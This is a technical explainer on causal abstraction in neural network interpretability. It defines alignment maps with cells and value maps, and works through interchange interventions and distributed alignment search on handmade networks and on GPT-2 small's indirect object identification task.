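# Mapping the variables of an algorithm onto the parts of a neural network in causal abstraction

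## What does it mean for a network to carry out an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when one causal description of a system is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Its main use in artificial intelligence is to test whether a neural network carries out an algorithm that a person can write down. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers, called its weights. To run the test, a researcher changes something inside the algorithm, makes the matching change inside the network, and compares the two outputs. The researcher finds the matching change using an alignment map, which assigns parts of the network to the variables of the algorithm. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal parts.

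Anyone who has a network's weights can record every intermediate value and follow the arithmetic from input to output, as a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out. But this does little to answer the questions people usually have, such as whether the model will handle a new kind of input. For those, they want a higher-level description, something like a few lines of pseudocode, and some assurance that it is true of the network and not merely plausible.

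### Why a verbal account is not yet testable

In a small task called hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. So (triangle, triangle, square, square) and (triangle, square, triangle, square) get a "yes", while (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) gets a "no". The task comes from psychology, where David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983 (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons and most other primates have not shown that they can. Some researchers argued that it needs symbolic machinery and that neural networks would never generalise on it properly, but networks with ordinary training later did.

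Suppose someone trains such a network and explains its success by saying that it checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Testing it on more examples won't show whether that's true. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, and a table of 81 stored answers gets every one right without checking any pair. Geiger and colleagues describe a less obvious alternative, a circuit that works out whether the first pair matches and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with no component for the second pair alone. All three procedures give the same answer on every input and differ only in their intermediate steps.

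The verbal account makes only a very loose claim about what happens between the network's input and output. Saying that a value for the first pair exists somewhere in the network rules out almost nothing, because the activations (the values the network computes on a given input) depend on the input, and some function of them will nearly always track whether two of the objects match. The claim is at serious risk of being false only when it assigns each step to a particular part of the network.

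### Causal models and interventions

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers first write both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write the pair-checking algorithm with seven variables: four inputs $X_1$ to $X_4$, two intermediate variables, and an output.

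$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

An expression in square brackets is true if the statement inside holds and false otherwise. $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are high-level variables, meaning variables of the proposed algorithm. A network can be described in the same way, with one variable per neuron and the weights supplying the rules. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents the algorithm and the network side by side in this form.

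An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that would normally compute it, and leaves every other rule unchanged. For example, if the algorithm receives two matching pairs, $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and $Z$ are all true. If we then force $Y_2$ to be false, $Z$ also becomes false, even though the objects in the second pair still match. No ordinary input produces this combination, which is why interventions can distinguish procedures that behave identically in normal use.

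The algorithm's variable has only two possible values, so it's obvious which one to force, but nobody knows in advance which activations in a trained network mean "the pair doesn't match". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the value from another run. The researcher runs one input, called the source, and records the value of some variable, then runs a second input, called the base, while holding that variable at the recorded value. This operation is also called activation patching. Causal scrubbing, a method that states its hypothesis as a match between two graphs, uses a closely related operation.

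Geiger and colleagues give a network small enough to do this by hand. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two layers of four neurons and a single output neuron. The first layer computes differences and replaces anything negative with zero:

$$H_1 = \max(0, X_1 - X_2), \qquad H_2 = \max(0, X_2 - X_1)$$

$H_3$ and $H_4$ do the same for the second pair. If the first pair matches, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both 0; if it doesn't, exactly one of them is 1. Write $a$ for $H_1 + H_2$ and $b$ for $H_3 + H_4$. The remaining layers then compute

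$$O = \max(0,\ |a - b| - 0.99\,(a + b))$$

where an output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no". (The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but the network only solves the task if they are −0.99.)

The hypothesis is that $H_1$ and $H_2$ together correspond to $Y_1$, which represents whether the first pair is equal. The base input is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0, 1, 1).

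| Step | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Run the base input | First pair equal, second not: "no" | $H$ = (0, 0, 0, 1), output 0.01: "no" |
| Run the source input and record | First pair not equal | $H_1$ = 1, $H_2$ = 0 |
| Rerun the base input with the recorded value | Neither pair equal: "yes" | $H$ = (1, 0, 0, 1), output 0: "yes" |

The answer flips in both, as the hypothesis predicts.

If we keep the same verbal account but say that $H_1$ alone carries the value, the swap above still works, because $H_2$ was 0 in both runs. The swap fails when the source is (0, 1, 1, 1). The first pair of this input doesn't match either, so the algorithm again predicts "yes", but the mismatch now shows up in $H_2$, and $H_1$ is 0. Copying $H_1$ just replaces a 0 with a 0, so the network still gives "no". Whether the verbal account passes the test therefore depends on which location we assign to the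 value.

One successful swap is therefore weak evidence. An exhaustive test tries every combination of base and source inputs, for each high-level variable and for sets of them. With three shapes, this takes 6,561 swaps for each of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and 531,441 to swap both at once from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues supply code that confirms the match for a larger handmade network of this kind.

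A location can pass every test without representing the relation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ itself. Two neurons that only stored copies of $X_1$ and $X_2$ would pass too, because copying both objects across also copies their relation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) examines this possibility. In networks trained on hierarchical equality, the representations of the two equalities do not break down into representations of the individual objects. In a language model, however, what had looked like a relation between two words turned out to be the two word identities, stored side by side.

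### Locations in a transformer, and a task to go with them

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has many more places to look for a variable than the few in the toy network, and they are of several kinds. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for this work, is a convenient example.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's place in the sequence is its token position. At every position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The model has 12 layers, and each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Part of that work falls to attention heads, 12 per layer. A head takes information from the current position and earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the content, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Wang, Variengien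 and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step as

$$x_i \ \rightarrow\ x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at layer $i$ and $h_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in that layer. The other part of each layer is a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which handles each position separately. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

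A neuron, strictly speaking, is one unit in such a feed-forward network, though many papers use the word for any single coordinate of an activation vector. A subspace is the part of the vector that lies along a chosen set of directions, which need not line up with the coordinates. A single neuron is the special case of one direction that runs along a coordinate axis. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two bits along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so that each neuron holds a mixture of the two bits while each tilted direction holds exactly one.

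A location might be "the output of head 9 in layer 9 at the last token", or "these three directions in the residual stream after layer 6". The standard task for testing such claims on a language model is indirect object identification, or IOI. A prompt names two people, then repeats one name as the giver of something, and stops just before the recipient. One example, slightly shortened from a dataset on Hugging Face, is "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana", the name that appears only once.

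Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model, presumably using a stricter criterion than whether the correct name outscores one other name. The task is attractive partly because the answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

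The task also has an obvious algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far.
2. Drop any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the one that's left.

Wang and colleagues matched these steps to attention heads in the network. In their account, some heads act at the second mention of the repeated name and signal the duplication. Two other groups act at the final token: one steers attention away from the repeated name, and the other copies the remaining name to the output. The whole circuit has 26 heads, including some that play supporting roles. Unlike the networks in the equality experiments, GPT-2 small was not trained specifically for its task, so nobody could assume that it followed the textbook procedure. Sutter and colleagues use both tasks to examine how much a researcher's freedom in choosing the alignment map can distort the result.

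### Where the method came from

In an early answer from 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its states to the states of a computation, such that the steps of one follow the steps of the other. Putnam himself and John Searle later argued that a contrived enough mapping lets almost any object run almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Geiger and colleagues (2025) turn that reply into a definition: a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an exact causal simplification of the network, once the activations are re-described using a transformation from some permitted class. Researchers disagree about which class to permit.

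The mathematics comes from work on causal models that had little to do with neural networks. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a detailed model and a coarse one can both be right about the same system. One of their examples is total cholesterol. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify a single intervention. They consider a coarse model sound if it is an exact transformation of the detailed one, which means that intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result into the coarse model's variables gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the coarse model.

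Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this definition too permissive. Two models that plainly differ can count as equivalent under it, because the translation of interventions can be chosen separately from the translation of states, and the probabilities over background conditions can also be chosen. They proposed a series of stricter definitions, in which the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. The last is constructive abstraction, where each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats it as the central notion.

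Interchange interventions on language models first developed somewhat separately from this theory. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied how BERT, an early transformer from Google, decides whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. Their algorithm had a single intermediate variable, the relation between the two differing words, which a "not" in the sentences reverses. They considered 36 places where BERT might store this relation (12 layers at each of three tokens). Probes, which are small classifiers that predict a value from the activations, could recover the relation at 34 of them. This shows that the information is present almost everywhere, but it doesn't show where the model uses it.

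They then chose the most promising location and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. BERT matched the algorithm perfectly only within certain subsets of the data. The largest had 98 of the 2,678 examples, far more than chance would produce, though their search may have missed larger subsets. They described the method as "not yet formally grounded".

A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) grounded interchange interventions in constructive abstraction in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their procedure has three stages: state the algorithm, search for an alignment, and test it with swaps. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. If so, replacing the intermediate sum for the base input (1, 2, 3) with the one for the source input (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Each candidate alignment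 is a separate hypothesis about where the network stores and uses a value. There were far too many candidates to try them all, so they restricted the search to a few token positions for each variable. On a harder language task, a BERT model with 88 per cent accuracy matched parts of the proposed algorithm on a sizeable share of the examples, while a weaker model with 46 per cent accuracy did so on far fewer.

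## What does an alignment map consist of?

An alignment map has two parts. The first sorts the network's variables into groups, one for each high-level variable and one for any left over. The second is a set of functions, each of which computes the value of one high-level variable from the activations in its group. Informal claims, such as "these four neurons represent whether the first pair matches", usually give only the first part. That is enough to carry out a swap, but the exact definition of success also requires the second part, which specifies which activations mean "match" and which mean "mismatch".

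### Cells and value maps

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues write an alignment as a pair $\langle \Pi, \pi \rangle$. $\Pi$ is a partition, so it puts every variable of the network into exactly one cell. Each high-level variable $X$ has its own cell $\Pi_X$, which can't be empty. The remaining variables go into the unmapped cell $\Pi_\bot$, which can. $\pi$ is a family of value maps, one for each high-level variable:

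$$\pi_X : \mathrm{Val}(\Pi_X) \to \mathrm{Val}(X)$$

Val stands for the set of possible values, so $\pi_X$ takes a setting of all the variables in the cell and returns a value of $X$.

A value map must be surjective, meaning that every value of $X$ comes from at least one setting of the cell. For example, a group of neurons whose activations can only mean "true" can't stand for a true-or-false variable. A value map may also be partial, meaning that some settings may have no high-level value. Beckers and Halpern had required a value for every setting, but dropping that requirement matters in practice because nobody knows how to interpret activations that the network never produces.

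*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that several settings of a cell can share one high-level value, in which case the algorithm does not distinguish them. Much of the simplification comes from this grouping. For example, the infinitely many possible settings of four neurons can map to just two values of a variable for whether two objects match.

Since the cells don't overlap, no neuron can belong to two high-level variables. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) call this the "localist" assumption in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. It often fails in trained networks, so the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* first rotates the activations, then builds cells from directions instead of neurons. Some papers use "alignment map" only for the transformation of the activations,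 without the assignment of cells to variables. In *Parasite Features* (2026), for example, the term means a learned invertible function.

### Matching interventions

The cells and value maps determine two further maps. One is the state map $\tau$, which takes a complete record of the network's activations and returns a value for every variable in the algorithm. It applies each value map to its own cell and ignores the unmapped cell.

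The intervention map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If a researcher fixes the whole cell $\Pi_X$ to some setting $z$, the matching intervention on the algorithm fixes $X$ to $\pi_X(z)$. Fixing several whole cells at once corresponds to fixing several high-level variables. Interventions on only part of a cell or on the unmapped cell have no counterpart in the algorithm, so $\omega$ is undefined for them.

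Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm, and let Solve return the values that all the variables take once a model has run. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every network intervention $i$ that has a counterpart,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

This is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues, with the cells and value maps supplying both translations. Intervening and then translating (the left side) gives the same result as translating first and then intervening (the right side), so intervening and abstracting commute.

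Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition includes ordinary agreement between the network and the algorithm on every input. It also covers all the high-level variables, so it is stricter than interchange intervention accuracy, which only compares outputs.

The definition constrains the effects of interventions but constrains the wiring much less. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2021 that every neuron in one layer may feed every neuron in the next, while the algorithm has only a few dependencies. The match can still hold if information about the third number reaches the place that stores the sum of the first two, as long as changing the third number never changes what the stored value does. According to Tull and colleagues, grouping neurons produces a coarser model with its own working rules only if the partition fits the network's causal structure.

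*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* therefore defines a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each rule of the algorithm also matches its own part of the network. Lorenz and Tull prove which partitions allow this, but leave open how often typical examples meet the condition. The standard experiments test the weaker relation.

### A network built to pass

The clearest complete example is a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for hierarchical equality. It is a larger relative of the toy network with inputs of 0 and 1. The objects are a pentagon, a square and a triangle, and two arbitrary numbers encode each one:

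- pentagon: (0.012, −0.301)
- square: (−0.812, 0.456)
- triangle: (0.682, 0.333)

Four objects therefore need eight input neurons, $N_1$ to $N_8$. Two hidden layers of eight neurons follow, and then two output neurons, which makes 26 in all. Write $u_1$ to $u_4$ for the codes of the four objects. The first half of the first hidden layer computes

$$(H_1, H_2) = \max(0,\ u_1 - u_2), \qquad (H_3, H_4) = \max(0,\ u_2 - u_1)$$

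separately for each of the two numbers in a code. $H_5$ to $H_8$ do the same for the second pair. Write $a$ for the sum of $H_1$ to $H_4$, and $b$ for the sum of $H_5$ to $H_8$. Each sum is zero if its pair matches and positive if it doesn't.

In the second hidden layer, four neurons hold $\max(0, a-b)$, $\max(0, b-a)$, $a$ and $b$, and the other four are always zero. With the weights given by Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, the notebook that accompanies the paper, the outputs are

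$$O_{\text{no}} = |a-b| - 0.999999\,(a+b), \qquad O_{\text{yes}} = 10^{-14}$$

and the larger one gives the answer. (The paper's diagram labels the two output neurons the wrong way round.)

The alignment then looks like this:

| High-level variable | Cell | Value map |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ to $X_4$, the objects | Two input neurons each | The shape with that code; otherwise undefined |
| $Y_1$, first pair equal | $H_1$ to $H_4$ | True if all are zero; false for six other settings; otherwise undefined |
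| $Y_2$, second pair equal | $H_5$ to $H_8$ | The same |
| $Z$, the answer | $O_{\text{no}}$ and $O_{\text{yes}}$ | "Yes" if $O_{\text{yes}}$ is larger, "no" if not |
| None | All eight neurons of the second hidden layer | None |

The other six settings come from the six ordered pairs of different shapes. A square followed by a pentagon gives (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0), and a pentagon followed by a square gives (0.824, 0, 0, 0.757). All six correspond to the same value in the algorithm, "unequal".

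For example, an interchange intervention can run the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) with $Y_1$ set to the value it takes on the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle).

| Step | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Run the base input | $Y_1$ true, $Y_2$ false: "no" | $a$ = 0, $b$ = 1.617, $O_{\text{no}}$ = 0.0000016: "no" |
| Run the source input and record | $Y_1$ false | $H_1$ to $H_4$ = (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0) |
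| Rerun the base input with the recorded value | $Y_1$ false, $Y_2$ false: "yes" | $a$ = 1.581, $b$ = 1.617, $O_{\text{no}}$ = −3.162: "yes" |

Applying the value maps to the network's final state gives two pentagons, a triangle and a square, with $Y_1$ false, $Y_2$ false and $Z$ "yes". The algorithm ends in the same state, with $Y_1$ false even though the two pentagons match.

The $3^4 = 81$ possible inputs give $(3^4)^2 = 6{,}561$ swaps for each equality variable and $(3^4)^3 = 531{,}441$ for both at once. Each cell takes only seven values, so many of these swaps insert the same values into the same input. There are 81 × 7 = 567 distinct swaps for each variable and 81 × 7 × 7 = 3,969 for both.

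For this network, algebra can replace the enumeration, since everything after the first hidden layer depends only on $a$ and $b$. There are three cases:

- If both are zero, $O_{\text{no}}$ is zero, which is just below $O_{\text{yes}}$, and the answer is "yes".
- If exactly one is zero, $O_{\text{no}}$ is a millionth of the other. This is small but far above $10^{-14}$, so the answer is "no".
- If neither is zero, $O_{\text{no}}$ is roughly minus twice the smaller one, and the answer is "yes".

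The same three cases apply wherever the values of $a$ and $b$ came from, so every swap succeeds.

In the notebook, Geiger tested a sample of 2,048 swaps, using 20 objects with random codes instead of three shapes, and the network matched the algorithm on every swap. An exhaustive test with 20 objects would need 25.6 billion swaps for $Y_1$ alone. Researchers usually have to rely on a sample when they test a trained network, because nobody designed its weights and no short proof is available.

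### Getting the value maps from real runs

Nobody wrote out the value maps for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ by inspecting the weights. In practice, a researcher chooses the cells and says how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's inputs, for example which code stands for the square. Geiger and colleagues show how to construct the value maps for the other variables from that:

1. Run an input through the network and record the setting $z$ of the cell.
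2. Run the corresponding input through the algorithm and record the value $y$ of the high-level variable.
3. Let the value map send $z$ to $y$, and repeat for every input.

The value map is undefined for any setting that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues had already used this construction in 2021 for the BERT language model, where the value map was a lookup table from the activations on dataset examples to the values the algorithm computed on the same examples. Such a table has no entries for activations that occur only on other inputs.

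The value map also limits which interventions on the network have a counterpart in the algorithm. If it only covers activations from real runs, only interchange interventions have one, because they insert such activations. Tull and colleagues distinguish a strong form of causal abstraction, which requires agreement for all possible settings of the cells and inputs, from a weaker form that considers only settings the data can produce. They think the strong form is unrealistic to check in a deep network.

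Even the handmade network fails the strong form. Suppose we set $H_1$ to $10^{-7}$ and $H_2$, $H_3$ and $H_4$ to zero, so that $a$ is also $10^{-7}$. If the second pair matches, $O_{\text{no}}$ is $10^{-13}$ and the answer is "no", as though the first pair were unequal. If the second pair is a triangle and a square, $O_{\text{no}}$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and the answer is again "no", as though the first pair were equal. No value map can therefore give this setting one consistent meaning. The weaker form holds only because no combination of the three shapes produces this setting.

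### When no value map exists

The construction fails if two inputs give the same setting of a cell but the algorithm computes different values for them, because the value map would have to send one setting to two values. Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction then fails for that alignment.

This is why $H_1$ alone failed as a location for $Y_1$ in the toy network. $H_1$ is 0 for a matching pair and also for the pair (0, 1), so a value map would have to send 0 to both true and false. Copying $H_1$ from either source sets it to 0, but the algorithm predicts opposite answers for the two swaps, so one of them must fail.

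The design of a transformer guarantees some collisions of this kind. In GPT-2 small, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The earlier prompt, in which Kristi gives away the mango, has the same text up to and including "mango" as a second prompt in which Juana gives it away. The activations at "mango" are therefore identical in both, so no cell at that token can hold the high-level variable "which name occurs twice".

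Apart from such cases, collisions are rare in large networks, because two different inputs hardly ever produce exactly the same activation vector when it has hundreds of coordinates. A value map in the form of a lookup table therefore nearly always exists, even for a badly chosen cell, so its existence is very weak evidence for an alignment.

The network for adding three numbers that Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 makes this vivid. With $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the numbers, it has three hidden neurons:

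$$H_1 = x + y, \qquad H_2 = z, \qquad H_3 = x + y, \qquad O = H_1 + H_2$$

The third neuron, $H_3$, holds the intermediate sum as accurately as the first, $H_1$, but its weight in the output is zero. If we make $H_3$ the cell for the intermediate sum, its value map is as simple as possible, because the activation is the sum itself. But if we repeat the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) using $H_3$, the output stays at 6. With $H_1$ as the cell, the same swap changes the output to 12. Only the intervention shows that $H_1$ belongs in the cell for the intermediate sum and $H_3$ in the unmapped cell.

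### Three steps from network to algorithm

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three simpler operations, carried out in order:

- **Marginalisation** removes the variables in the unmapped cell. The variables that used to feed them now feed directly into the variables that they influenced.
- **Variable merge** turns each remaining cell into a single variable, whose value is the full list of activations in the cell.
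- **Value merge** applies the value maps, so that different lists with the same meaning become one value.

In the handmade network, marginalisation removes the second hidden layer and leaves 18 of the 26 neurons. Variable merge groups these neurons into seven variables, the same number as in the algorithm. Value merge then reduces the seven settings of each equality cell to true or false, and the two output scores to "yes" or "no".

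The paper also works through a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons and one output:

$$Y_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = x_1 + x_2, \quad Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

One of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ is always zero, and the other is the gap between the two numbers. The larger number equals half their sum plus half their gap. For 9 and 4, this gives ½(5 + 0 + 13) = 9.

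Marginalising $Y_3$ means the rule for $Z$ must compute the sum directly from the inputs, so it becomes $Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. Merging $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ gives a new variable $Y^*$ whose values are pairs of numbers such as (5, 0). These two steps don't change how the model responds to interventions on the variables that remain.

For the value merge, Geiger and colleagues reduce $Y^*$ to a single bit, which is 1 if $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$ and 0 otherwise. (The condition they print is $Y_1 \geq 0$, which is always true; $Y_2 = 0$ gives the split they describe.) The final rule picks the first number if the bit is 1 and the second if it is 0:

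$$Z = Y^* x_1 + (1 - Y^*)\,x_2$$

The simplified model checks which number is larger, then outputs it. It fails the test for a constructive abstraction of the network, although the paper presents it as one. The two models agree on every ordinary input but can give different outputs when someone intervenes on $Y^*$. With (1, 2) as the base and (9, 4) as the source, the merged neurons hold (5, 0) on the source input, and inserting these values into the base run gives ½(5 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 4. In the simplified model, the same swap sets the bit to 1, so the model outputs the first number of the base, which is 1.

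The bit fails because it discards the size of the gap, which the output depends on. The gap itself, $g = Y_1 + Y_2$, is a coarser value that works, with the rule $Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(g + x_1 + x_2)$. It merges (5, 0) with (0, 5), which is harmless because the two always have the same effect on $Z$. With this cell, the network supports the algorithm "take the average and add half the gap", not "find the larger number and copy it". Someone who looked only at inputs and outputs, or who stopped after reading the bit off the activations, could easily choose the wrong algorithm.

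An earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues gives an even smaller example. A variable $X$ is 0 or 1, and a second variable is always $X + 2$. If a value map sends both values of $X$ to "true", then setting $X$ to "true" would have to make the second variable both 2 and 3, which no rule can do. Two settings of a cell may share a high-level value only if swapping one for the other changes nothing else in the algorithm.

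Merging too little is a different kind of fault. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described a bird trained to peck at anything red. It's misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A model that keeps crimson and scarlet apart can still be an exact abstraction, but it's misleading in the same way, because the difference has no effect on the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

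Merging can also be correct but go so far that it removes what distinguishes one algorithm from another. Geiger and colleagues apply the three operations to bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Marginalisation removes the individual comparisons and leaves the list after each pass. Variable merge then combines the passes, so that each position in the list has one variable containing its whole history, and value merge replaces that history with the item that ends up there. The result is an exact abstraction that maps an unsorted list to a sorted one. Any other correct sorting method would reduce to the same model, so a network could match it perfectly without using bubble sort.

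## Should a variable be assigned to neurons, attention heads or subspaces?

The cells of the handmade network are sets of neurons because Geiger and colleagues wired it that way. In a trained network, a researcher has to choose what to build the cells from, and the main candidates are single neurons, whole components such as attention heads or layers, linear subspaces, and features from a sparse autoencoder. This choice is a guess about how the network stores information, and a wrong guess can make a correct algorithm fail the test.

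### What each unit takes for granted

Assigning a variable to a single neuron assumes a privileged basis, in which each coordinate of the activation vector has its own meaning. This is plausible inside an MLP, where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. It is less plausible in the residual stream, which the heads and MLPs read from and write to through matrix multiplications. These would work just as well if someone rotated the whole space and adjusted the matrices to match.

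Heads and layers are coarser. Assigning a variable to a head means copying the head's entire output, which assumes that the head does nothing else that matters for the task. The extreme case is swapping the full residual stream at one token, which copies everything the model has computed at that position and so can't separate two variables stored there.

Assigning variables to linear subspaces assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that the network stores each variable along its own set of directions. These directions may each involve every neuron. The standard search method also requires the directions for different variables to be perpendicular. In *Distributed Alignment Search*, an introduction to that method, Laird (2024) derives this requirement from the independence of the variables, but it is a further assumption. A network could store two independent bits along directions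 60 degrees apart and still recover each exactly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. This representation is still linear, but it can include more concepts than the vector has coordinates, provided that only a few are active at once. The autoencoder learns its dictionary without using any proposed algorithm. Its reconstruction is only approximate, so it isn't strictly an invertible translation.

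Finally, the encoding may not be linear. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a variable that holds a whole number, with each digit treated as a separate variable. An intervention can change the tens digit of 47 to 8 without changing the units digit, giving 87. No rotation could separate the two digits, because there is only one coordinate to rotate. Non-linear translations can handle such cases, but a map that flexible can also find variables that the network doesn't use.

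### Two bits on tilted axes

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* includes a network small enough to show how cells made of neurons go wrong. The task is Boolean conjunction: the answer is true only if both inputs are true. The algorithm copies the first input into $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, then outputs "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The network has two hidden neurons, whose weights are the sine and cosine of 20 degrees:

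$$H_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2, \qquad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

A positive $O$ means true. The network gets all four inputs right:

| Input | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80: false |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.52: false |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.20: false |
| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.08: true |

Suppose we assign $V_1$ to $H_1$ and $V_2$ to $H_2$, then take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying $V_1$ from the source to the base makes both of the algorithm's variables true, so it outputs true. In the network, $H_1$ becomes 0.598 and $H_2$ stays at 0.940, so the output is −0.26, which means false. This is the only one of the 16 combinations of base and source on which swapping $H_1$ fails, so the wrong alignment scores 94 per cent, and a small sample of swaps could easily miss it.

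Regrouping the neurons doesn't help. Each neuron holds a mixture of both bits, so $V_1$ and $V_2$ each need both neurons, but cells can't overlap. If we give both neurons to $V_1$, $V_2$ has no cell, and every swap of $V_1$ also copies the second bit.

The remedy is to describe the same two activations along tilted axes:

$$Y_1 = 0.940\,H_1 + 0.342\,H_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.342\,H_1 + 0.940\,H_2$$

Substituting the formulas for $H_1$ and $H_2$ gives $Y_1 = x_1$ and $Y_2 = x_2$, so each new coordinate holds one bit. In the swap that failed before, the base has $Y$ = (0, 1) and the source has $Y$ = (1, 1), so copying $Y_1$ gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives $H$ = (0.598, 1.282) and an output of 0.08, which counts as true. This swap changes both neurons, so it includes the rise in $H_2$ that the first attempt left out. With these cells, all 16 combinations succeed.

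An invertible translation doesn't change the network itself. Geiger and colleagues prove that it always gives an exact transformation of the original model, so it loses nothing.

### Translate, swap, translate back

The same three steps work for any invertible translation $R$. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the activation vectors on the base and source inputs. Let $P$ keep the translated coordinates in the variable's cell and set the others to zero, and let $I$ leave a vector unchanged. A distributed interchange intervention replaces $h_b$ with

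$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R(h_b) + P\,R(h_s)\big)$$

To swap several variables at once, the researcher gives each its own coordinates and its own source. If $R$ is a rotation, the formula simplifies. Put the directions to be swapped into the columns of a matrix $Q$, each with length one and perpendicular to the rest. Then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The swap takes the difference between the two runs, keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. In the conjunction example, the single column of $Q$ and the difference between the two runs are both (0.940, 0.342), so the swap adds the whole difference.

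After such a swap, each neuron's new value still depends partly on the base input, so Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory to interventions that edit the rule that sets a neuron's value instead of replacing it. They show that these edits behave like ordinary interventions on the translated variables. For example, setting $Y_1$ and then $Y_2$ gives the same result as the reverse order, and setting $Y_1$ twice leaves only the second value.

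### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the angle in a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by gradient descent. For each pair of base and source inputs, the algorithm gives the output that the swap should produce. DAS performs the swap with its current rotation, measures how far the network's output is from that target, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the gap. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Before the search, the researcher must choose the algorithm, the activation vector to search, and the number of dimensions for each variable.

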